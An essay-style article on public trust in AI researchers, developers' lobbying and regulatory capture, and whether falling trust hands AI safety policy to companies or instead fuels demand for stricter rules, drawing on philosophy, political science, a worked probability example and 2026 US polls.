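# Public trust in AI researchers and the influence of developers on safety decisions

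## AI researchers, public trust and the decisions at stake

Public trust in AI researchers is the willingness of people outside the field to rely on what researchers tell them about artificial intelligence without being able to check it. Hardly anyone can check such claims. For example, only a small number of specialists can test whether a new AI model would help a novice break into a hospital's computers, and everyone else has to trust what they report or go without an answer.

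Governments are in much the same position when they make safety decisions, which are choices about what precautions to require for AI systems, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. Developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have much of the knowledge governments need, but they also stand to gain or lose a lot of money from these decisions. Many people therefore argue that if the public stops trusting AI researchers, policy will follow the companies that can pay for lobbying. They may be right, but it is hard to tell when people use "AI researchers" for everyone from a university lecturer to a chief executive, and treat several steps of cause and effect as one.

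### Who counts as an AI researcher

In the broad sense, an AI researcher is anyone who studies or builds AI systems, whether at a university, a non-profit, a government institute or a company. Surveys often don't define the group more narrowly. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) had American adults rate AI science and its scientists on 13 items, including competence and trustworthiness, and compared the answers with ratings of climate science and of science in general. The ratings are useful for comparing fields, but they can't separate views of professors from views of OpenAI engineers, because respondents may have had either in mind.

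University researchers can mostly choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they lack equipment and access. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than computer science departments can support. Developers also keep their best models closed, so academics often study them from the outside.

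Non-profit and government evaluators test models that others have built. For example, METR is a non-profit that measures what leading models can do. These evaluators don't sell chatbots, but they too have professional and financial ties. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from developers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the money comes from a small group of donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues generally handle these ties in good faith. The ties could still create a conflict of interest, which is a stake, usually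 money or career, that could bias an expert's judgement.

University researchers and evaluators are independent in the sense that no developer employs them, but some still depend on developers for money, computing power or access to models.

Researchers who work for developers see the most but have the least freedom to talk about it. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before publication. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and staff who expected a paper to fail that review wondered why they should start the project. This is one person's account of one company, though any firm with a product to protect has a similar incentive. Still, these researchers do not simply repeat their employers' line. Employees of OpenAI,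 Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

Some leaders of AI companies have scientific training, and politicians may listen to them as they would to a scientist. But these leaders are responsible for the company's business, so their advice to a senator is a developer's advice. The claim about lobbying only makes sense if they count as developers.

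### Trust, trustworthiness and deference

Philosophers treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. Someone who trusts accepts the risk of being let down and counts on the other person to be both competent at the task and willing to do it. A trustworthy person deserves that reliance because they are competent, honest and concerned for those who rely on them, though how much the motive matters is disputed. Trust can also be limited to particular matters. A voter might trust an OpenAI engineer to measure how well a model writes malicious code but not to say whether OpenAI should sell the model.

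People often misjudge who deserves their trust. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients who trusted him as people ordinarily trust doctors. They were right about his skill but wrong about his intentions. A parent who refuses a sound vaccine for her child because she thinks the scientists behind it are lying makes the opposite mistake. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophy on the subject, Worsnip notes that denying established science of this kind can be deadly.

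The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that some misplaced trust is unavoidable, because people need trust only where they have no proof. In a later Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. A fall in trust is therefore not bad in itself, since if researchers had become less trustworthy, the public would be right to trust them less.

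O'Neill also doubts that polls capture trust very well. People may trust one doctor more than another, or trust a doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, yet they drop these distinctions when answering a pollster. They also say they distrust institutions whose services they choose to keep using. Distrust is also more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never thought about AI researchers neither trusts nor distrusts them, but a survey that forces an answer will record an opinion anyway. For the claim about lobbying, the most useful measure is probably how much people trust researchers relative to developers, because developers would gain no advantage if trust in both fell by the same amount.

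Deference means believing something on an expert's word. In its weak form, as Worsnip describes it, a lay person gives the expert's word significant weight alongside whatever else she knows. In its strong form, she sets her own judgement aside and believes what the experts say. Either way, she first has to identify the experts. Titles and posts are easy to see but do not guarantee reliability. She needs to know whether someone has a record of being right, but assessing that takes expertise.

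Worsnip also separates questions of fact from questions of value. An epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads but has no special authority on how to weigh infections against a child's lost schooling. Likewise, an AI researcher may be the right person to ask how likely an accident is, but how much risk is worth running for the benefits is a question of value. Most safety decisions involve both kinds of question.

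### Who makes safety decisions

Legislatures, regulators and the developers themselves all make safety decisions, and a researcher's word reaches each of them by a different route.

In the US Congress, a bill on AI generally needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). State legislatures also pass laws, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think they may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A researcher who wants a law has to persuade many legislators or the voters who elect them.

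AI researchers and developers can advise lawmakers at public hearings or in closed meetings. In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the press and public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. They are not neutral, since they had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings. Still, people outside a closed meeting cannot see whose advice counted or test what the speakers claimed.

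Public opinion affects legislators most directly, and its influence depends on salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. In one poll on the midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, utility bills and the environment, so voters who care a great deal about a local data centre may care very little about how OpenAI tests its models.

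Regulators and standards bodies work out the details that laws leave open, such as which models count as advanced and what tests they must pass. These details can determine who a rule applies to. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, give the example of industry efforts to raise a computing-power threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

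Researchers reach regulators through advisory groups and technical reports, or by taking government jobs. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new US federal group, commissioned a report at its first meeting on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Researchers who write such reports can influence officials without most voters learning their names, but this influence depends on whether the officials trust them.

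Where no rule applies, the developer decides how long to test a model, what to hold back and when to stop. Many of these decisions fall to developers in the United States, where President Trump has called on the industry to police itself on safety. Founders welcomed the call, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Researchers inside a company can report test results, object in meetings or, at the extreme, resign, and outside evaluators can send in their findings. Managers then choose whether to act, and public trust in researchers affects that choice only indirectly, for instance if a public warning frightens customers.

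### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Lobbying covers organised efforts to influence public decisions. The definition in OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) is a wide one: it takes in attempts to sway officials, the media or a wider audience, and it includes elections. The main forms are these:

- **Direct contact:** meetings with legislators and officials, formal comments on draft rules, suggested amendments.
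- **Campaign money:** donations, or spending through a super PAC, a US committee that can spend without limit on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Hashim and Irwin report.
- **Supplied information:** briefings, studies and forecasts, which can settle what officials think the problem is before anyone drafts a rule.
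- **Funded allies:** think tanks, trade associations and academics who carry a message to officials or the press.

Allies funded by developers are the biggest problem for the claim about trust. A developer that pays for university research may gain influence among people the public considers independent.

The OECD regards lobbying as a legitimate way to bring data and points of view into public decisions, and it applies the term to non-governmental organisations and research bodies as well as companies. AI researchers lobby too. Some of them, along with technology workers and individual donors, have backed candidates from both US parties who favour stronger safeguards, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026).

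Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 to find out which channels of influence matter in AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and industry influence over academics in 10. The team contacted no one who was working at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The counts show what informed outsiders noticed but do not measure how well any channel works.

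Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a high standard for proving it. An accuser has to give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

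In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because the railroads could make use of it. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss warn that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

They also think capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the rules worse, but the public still benefits from them. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had reached capture. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas the older theory of capture focused on big firms that welcome heavy regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. A legislator who follows a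 developer's advice because the advice is good has been influenced, but this is not capture.

### The claim in four links

With the terms in place, the claim that distrust of researchers hands policy to the companies breaks into four links:

1. Public trust in AI researchers falls.
2. Researchers' advice loses weight with the people who make safety decisions.
3. Developers' advice fills the gap.
4. Safety decisions change as a result.

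Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it holds. A committee chair may keep consulting the same professor whatever polls show about public trust in professors. If she stops, she may turn to trade unions, child-safety groups or state attorneys general before OpenAI. If she does consult OpenAI, its advice on a given bill may match what the professor would have told her. The claim also includes a judgement, which its supporters tend to leave unstated, that the changed decisions would be worse.

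People who believe that distrust strengthens lobbyists accept all four links. Others accept that trust may fall but deny that developers fill the gap, because they expect a suspicious public to distrust the companies too and demand stricter rules. Critics of deference to AI researchers can grant that researchers' advice loses weight but deny that safety decisions must get worse as a result, since researchers have their own interests and blind spots. A final group thinks public trust in researchers has little effect on the weight of their advice, because money, access and salience determine whom decision-makers listen to.

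## The case that distrust of researchers strengthens lobbyists

The case that distrust of AI researchers helps lobbyists can rest on three premises. The first is that officials cannot check technical claims about AI, so they have to rely on someone. The second is that lobbyists give legislators information and staff work they would otherwise go without. The third is that if officials discount independent researchers' advice, most of the remaining advice comes from people whose employers have money at stake. The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require a corrupt senator or a dishonest company.

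### Why officials have to rely on someone

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational, because a lay person can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, even if she could not follow the expert's reasoning.

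A senator who reads an evaluator's report that a new model can plan a cyberattack often can't judge whether the evaluator ran the tests well. She may lack the training even to understand the results. She can ask other people how good the evaluator is, much as a patient might ask several doctors about the local heart specialists, but Hardwig points out that she is then relying on even more experts. Experts have to rely on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

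A lay person can have rational grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, be lying or be covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks such charges do more damage among lay people than among the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument themselves and will detect a colleague's bias. So a lobbyist who wants the senator to ignore the report can point out who funds the evaluator, or where its staff used to work, without finding a mistake in the tests. The charge may be fair, but the senator has no good way to tell how much it should count.

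Hardwig also grants that when experts disagree and a lay person can't tell which of them is better, she has to suspend belief or decide on grounds that aren't rational. For a senator, suspending belief about a danger usually means leaving the law as it is. A developer that opposes a new rule therefore gains when the experts' disagreement stays unresolved, whereas researchers who want the rule have to win the argument.

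Hardwig wrote about when it is rational to believe an expert, but officials may not choose their experts so carefully. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) claims that, in practice, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise and get it from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

### What lobbyists give legislators

The evidence fits poorly with the common view of lobbying as a trade of campaign money for votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) noted that the typical donation from a political action committee was well under $1,000, and that donors gave most to legislators who already agreed with them. By one estimate they cite, farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra donations of only $180. Think tanks with no money to donate still got meetings. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, also describe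 the money-for-favours account as at odds with a large body of evidence. But Hall and Deardorff's donation figures predate super PACs, so they are a poor guide to what a fund of more than $100 million can do.

Lobbyists also spend most of their time with their allies, which is odd if they are trying to change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator influences policy by drafting amendments, negotiating and building coalitions, but she has too little time and staff to do this on every issue she cares about. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can save her hours of work by giving her an analysis, a draft speech or a count of likely votes. This gives her more resources to pursue the policies she already supports, without changing her preferences.

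How much the lobbyist gains depends on the kind of help he gives. If he gives the legislator material for a speech she was going to make anyway, she can spend the time she saves on other issues. But if he suggests an amendment and offers to help with the details, she may assign an aide to work on it, and her office then puts more of its own effort into the lobbyist's issue and less into others. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute, and they think most lobbying works this way.

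On this theory, developers only have to make friendly senators more effective, not convince hostile ones that their models are safe. Researchers can also help senators who want stronger rules, but they depend more on their reputation. Hall and Deardorff cite work by the political scientist Berry, who found that public-interest groups saw their accuracy and credibility as their main advantage in Washington. If people stop believing AI researchers, the researchers' help loses much of its value, because a senator gains little by citing an evaluator's report in a debate if her colleagues and voters think the evaluator is biased. A developer's lobbyist can still offer her opponents draft amendments and vote counts.

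Hall and Miler (2008) extended the theory to the period after a law passes, when lobbyists can help sympathetic legislators challenge a regulator's decisions. A developer could do this if an agency drafted a testing requirement that the company disliked.

Hall and Deardorff doubt that public-interest groups can balance business lobbying, even if those groups keep their credibility, because analysts and lobbyists cost money. They worry that Congress as a whole works hardest for groups that can afford to help it, even though no individual legislator has sold out. Each legislator already agreed with the lobbyist, so she can truthfully say that he just helped her do her job.

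AI policy has a similar imbalance. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023. If officials stopped listening to independent researchers, most of the people still asking for meetings would work for industry. But industry is much broader than OpenAI and its rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI could threaten, and any of them might try to sway a regulator. A publisher and a developer, for example, would probably want different rules on training data. So officials would probably still receive funded advice, but it might not all favour developers.

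### A worked example

Suppose an official has the deciding vote on a safety rule for a new model. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and she will vote for the rule if her estimate ends up above 55%.

A researcher tells her that the model is dangerous. If he is reliable, he is right 80% of the time. If he isn't, he is right half the time. A developer then tells her that the model is safe. She knows that the developer calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 70% of dangerous ones. For simplicity, assume that neither has influenced the other.

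If the official thinks the researcher is 90% likely to be reliable, she should expect him to be right 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). His warning raises her odds of danger from even to 77 to 23, or about 3.35 to 1. The developer's reassurance multiplies these odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers them to 2.47 to 1, a 71% probability of danger.

If she thinks the researcher is only 30% likely to be reliable, she should expect him to be right 59% of the time. The same two steps give odds of 1.44 to 1 and then 1.06 to 1, so her belief ends at 51%. If she ignores the developer, it stays at 59%.

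| Chance that the researcher is reliable | Does she count the developer's word? | Belief in danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 71% | Rule passes |
| 30% | Yes | 51% | Rule fails |
| 30% | No | 59% | Rule passes |

The developer gets its way in the middle row even though she knows about its bias and corrects for it properly. Its word is weak evidence, but the researcher's word has become almost as weak, so the two nearly cancel out.

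The argument therefore works only if trust in researchers falls relative to trust in the developer. Suppose the official becomes just as suspicious of the developer, giving it a 30% chance of being as informative as described and otherwise expecting it to call every model safe. She then puts the probability of danger at 57%, and the rule passes.

The exception is when trust is very low. If she thinks the researcher is less than about 17% likely to be reliable, her distrust alone blocks the rule, even if she ignores the developer completely.

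These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. An official who acted on anything above 50% would pass the rule in all three rows. The failure in the middle row is also not always a mistake. If the researcher deserves only 30%, the official should be at 51%, but if he is reliable, she should be at 75% and her distrust has led her badly wrong.

This legislator is also an unusual target for a lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff think that lobbyists will try to change a legislator's mind only if her preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, and that these conditions seldom occur together. The arithmetic is most useful for close votes on AI bills. During the long committee work before a vote, distrust would do harm mainly by making researchers less useful to their allies.

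### How developers influence policy

Developers can try to make officials trust them more relative to researchers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that company executives who oppose regulation often dismiss outside experts as "old" and out of date. The executives instead promote "the builders", who supposedly understand the systems too well to be afraid of them. If officials accept this, their relative trust in developers rises even if they think no better of the companies' motives.

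The study included 17 interviews: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence, asked whether anything was missing, and then asked which channels mattered most in AI policy.

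| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Funding labs, sharing computing power, promoting sympathetic scholars | 10 |
| Information management | Holding information back or releasing it selectively | 9 |
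| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Sponsored content, joint events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing down the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Much of this fits the premise that officials depend on companies for knowledge. Interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know the numbers better and can produce more of them. The staffer said that an official who agrees to argue on those terms will feel that "you're just losing." Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. The same staffer thought that extra expertise in congressional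 offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could mean that the technical staff were serving their funders or that they were catching bad ideas.

Donations rank surprisingly low in the table, but the interviews took place long before the 2026 campaign. One expert didn't consider donations a dominant channel at the time but expected them to become one.

Wei and colleagues found interviewees through expert lists, web searches and personal referrals, so the sample isn't random. They also showed interviewees a table of channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. They looked only for harmful influence by companies, and only on US policy for general-purpose AI. The study can't show whether companies gained influence because people trusted researchers less. The closest it comes is a discussion of public relations campaigns, and the interviewees couldn't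 say how well those worked.

### The argument that companies exploit gaps in the evidence

Developers can also benefit from uncertainty about the risks. In *Smokescreen*, an opinion piece, Hiscott (2025) argued that gaps in the safety evidence help delay regulation. Requiring good proof of harm before governments restrict AI sounds reasonable, but that proof is hard to get. Researchers mostly test models in the lab on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and a model may behave differently once the public uses it in ways no tester thought of. Developers do a large share of the safety research, and they have become much more secretive about their work since 2020. A company can therefore ask for evidence that it is best placed to produce and has a financial reason to withhold. Hiscott compared this to the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the harms of smoking.

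This argument fits well with the worked example. The developer only had to keep the official below 55%, and 51% was low enough, so it didn't have to convince her that the model was safe. Trust also matters more when evidence is thin, because an official who can't point to clear results has to decide whose judgement to accept.

Some evidence suggests that businesses don't meet the standard of evidence they ask of others. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for "evidence-based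 policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

That conclusion may be premature, because the businesses in the sample were not all AI developers, and a company may cite few sources because it is describing its own products. A request for evidence can also be sincere, since a rule that turns out to be unnecessary could delay useful products.

Hiscott acknowledges limits to the comparison with tobacco, because some leading figures at AI companies openly stress the dangers. Her cynical explanation is that they want to look like the only people who can solve the problem, so that regulators will rely on them. This is hard to test, because both silence and warnings would count as signs of self-interest. Such warnings can strongly influence officials who take them at face value. In the worked example, a developer that called a model "dangerous" would make the official 90% sure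 that it was, even with her low opinion of the researcher, because the developer so rarely says this about a safe model.

Hiscott's remedy is to pass rules that produce evidence. Developers would have to register their models, document risky behaviour, report on their precautions and monitor what happens after release, and institutes independent of industry would study the risks. She compares these rules to nutrition labels, which restrict a food company much less than a ban on an ingredient does. The rules would also help to show whether developers are sincere when they oppose strict limits on the grounds that the evidence is weak. A sincere developer should be fairly willing to help collect more, though it might still object to the cost or to revealing trade secrets.

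### Officials with advisers of their own

The original claim is about the public's trust in researchers, but the argument so far has been about officials' trust. An official may have advisers she trusts whatever voters think. Hall and Deardorff themselves note that legislators hear from colleagues, committee staff, executive agencies and Congress's own research services.

The public comments support this objection up to a point. Universities and civil society groups can put their evidence in front of regulators without first winning the public's trust, and Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone show little sign that companies capture regulators by controlling information. But they couldn't measure whether any of the evidence influenced a decision. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A study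 of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so officials can cite a researcher's advice without acting on it.

Public trust also lets researchers influence legislators through voters, which private advice can't do. Hall and Deardorff imagine an American Lung Association campaign that makes parents more worried about how air pollution affects children with asthma. A legislator who already wants cleaner air works harder for it, an opponent becomes less active and an undecided one may change sides. This only works if the parents believe the Association. A researcher might convince a senator in private that a model needs more testing, but the senator will have less reason to spend time on a bill if her voters think the danger is made up. The objection is therefore strongest for technical decisions that officials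 make out of public view, such as which tests a model has to pass, and weaker for bills that need votes from nervous legislators.

Politics also affects which advisers officials choose. Tran and colleagues cite a study of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. If legislators already rely on different experts depending on their party, a loss of trust among one party's voters could change whom that party's legislators listen to without changing the other party's advisers.

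## The case that public distrust leads to stricter rules

Voters who have stopped believing anyone in AI can ask the government to restrict all the companies. If enough voters do this, distrust makes safety rules stricter, contrary to the lobbying argument's assumption that developers gain influence when researchers lose credibility. Developers would then have good reason to want the public to trust researchers, or at least those who think the developers' products are safe.

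### Why people want rules from governments they think are corrupt

People in countries with bad governments tend to want more government intervention, even though thinking that officials take bribes would be a reason to want fewer officials. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) explain this in *Regulation and Distrust* with an economic model in which government is bad but unregulated business is worse.

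The model has two kinds of people. Honest people who start a business harm nobody, while dishonest ones harm everyone else, for example by polluting a river. Each business produces between 0 and 1 unit of output, with every value equally likely. A dishonest business always does more than 1 unit of harm, so society would be better off without it.

Voters can let anyone open a business or require a permit. Permit officials come from the same population as everyone else. Honest officials refuse every application because they can't tell which owners are honest. Dishonest officials sell permits for half a unit, the price that earns them the most, but honest owners won't pay. So under regulation, a business opens only if a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official and expects to produce more than half a unit.

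Write *u* for the share of people who are dishonest and *e* for the harm that each dishonest business does. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives honest owners, the net value to society is:

- **Without regulation:** 1/2 − *u* × *e*. Everyone opens a business and produces half a unit on average, and the dishonest ones do harm.
- **With regulation:** (*u*²/2) × (3/4 − *e*). The owner and the official must both be dishonest, only half of these owners produce enough to pay the bribe, and those who do produce three quarters of a unit on average.

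With *e* set at 1.5 for illustration, the results are:

| Share of people who are dishonest | Value without regulation | Value with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Regulation becomes the better choice once about 37% of people are dishonest. It still scores below zero, which is what a total ban on business would score, but it does less damage than leaving business alone. Voters who understand this will choose the corrupt regulator and wish he refused more permits. These voters also judge correctly how honest businesses are, which real voters may not.

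To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks whether "most people can be trusted". They compared the answers with the number of legal steps needed to open a business in up to 57 countries. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps between countries. The link held after they allowed for income, education and population, and also for distrust of major companies and of civil servants. It didn't hold among poor countries taken alone.

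They also compared individuals within the same country, using more than 60,000 answers for most questions. People with no confidence in major companies scored only 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for more government responsibility. People with no confidence in civil servants supported government responsibility about as much as everyone else. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were even slightly more likely to favour a planned economy, by 3.2 percentage points. People who distrusted foreign companies were 7.8 points more likely to favour one.

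These correlations don't prove that distrust causes regulation, and Aghion and colleagues call them only "consistent with" that. Heavy regulation could also cause distrust by giving officials more chances to demand bribes, as their model predicts. A country's legal tradition might affect both. Economists normally look for something that changes trust without directly changing regulation, but the team couldn't find a convincing candidate.

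The study is also only indirectly relevant to AI safety. Its main trust questions were about strangers, companies and officials, so they can't show what happens when people distrust scientists. Heavier regulation in low-trust countries also doesn't prove that big companies lost out, since they sometimes welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out of the market.

### Why companies do worse when voters are watching

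Lobbyists can still block rules that the public demands. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that whether they succeed depends largely on the issue's salience, or how important it is to voters. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he states his main finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

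Culpepper studied French, German, Dutch and Japanese rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The countries ended up with different rules, but in each one the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, managers benefited most from their lobbying capacity and the deference that legislators and reporters showed to their expertise.

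Managers also sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997, a former chief executive chaired a Dutch committee on corporate governance, and trade unions had no seat on it. The committee made forty voluntary recommendations, which companies largely ignored. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it was a success for the managers, because they kept their defences against takeovers.

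These advantages are much weaker once voters care about an issue. When executive pay became a public controversy, for example, reporters had a reason to learn the details and politicians could win votes by taking on the managers. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

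In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), which looks back at his book, Culpepper argues that businesses also depend on deference to experts, a point that counts directly against the lobbying argument. Companies appoint many of the experts on official committees, or send their own managers, so they lose one of their most useful resources when the public rejects experts. AI executives who present themselves as "the builders" are asking for this kind of deference, and a suspicious public may refuse it.

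Still, companies can win highly public fights. When Swiss voters considered a new inheritance tax, business associations united against it and said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated this claim, which helped turn the public against the tax. Governments can also be selective about which businesses they attack. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German carmakers. A government could similarly make a show of punishing one unpopular AI company while privately agreeing terms with the others.

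Culpepper also worries that public attention has become a weaker check on business, because it works only if people get the same news. If one party's voters hear every day about a dangerous model and the other party's voters never do, legislators in the second party have little reason to act.

### Banks, nuclear power and modified food

In an article for IPS Journal, Ngaire Woods (2026) applies the idea to AI. She argues that high distrust tends to produce demands for more restrictive regulation, and that in a crisis it can derail a whole technology. Her examples are these:

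- **Banks:** After the financial crisis of 2008, distrust of banks led to demands for stricter regulation.
- **Nuclear power:** After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, public opposition led the German government to shut down all of the country's nuclear plants.
- **Genetically modified food:** Biotechnology enjoyed high public confidence in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade European countries were considering bans. In the United States, the share of people who thought modified food was safe fell to 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020, although about 88% of surveyed scientists thought it was safe.

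Woods expects AI companies to have a similar problem, because people who can't check safety claims judge them by whether those in charge seem responsible. The companies also need customers, government contracts and permits for data centres, which a hostile public can make harder to get. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) makes a similar prediction and describes a cycle in which problems pile up, the public demands action and policymakers respond with new rules.

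Genetically modified food is the most useful of Woods's examples, because the public disagreed with scientists as well as companies. If the scientists were right, the case shows that distrust created pressure for stricter rules on a product that didn't need them. It is weaker evidence that such pressure becomes law, because Woods's figures for public doubt come from the United States, while the bans she mentions were under discussion in Europe.

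### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Americans already want stricter rules for AI, if polls are a good guide. The support is broad, but its size depends on the question.

| Poll | Question | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% | 23% |
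| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% | 13% |
| Politico/Public First | Should development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% | 31% |

The first row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also found that 91% of respondents thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

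Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports on a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. For another national poll in May, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call randomly chosen landlines and mobile phones.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer when asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad. The poll surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 points.

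The Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults online and offered a starker choice. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know which option to choose. A pause sounds like a bigger sacrifice than a safety standard, which may explain much of the drop from 86% to 48%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Distrust of people who warn

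This evidence fits the prediction that a distrustful public wants stricter rules. The Quinnipiac poll found that about three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust of companies and distrust of researchers can have opposite effects on policy.

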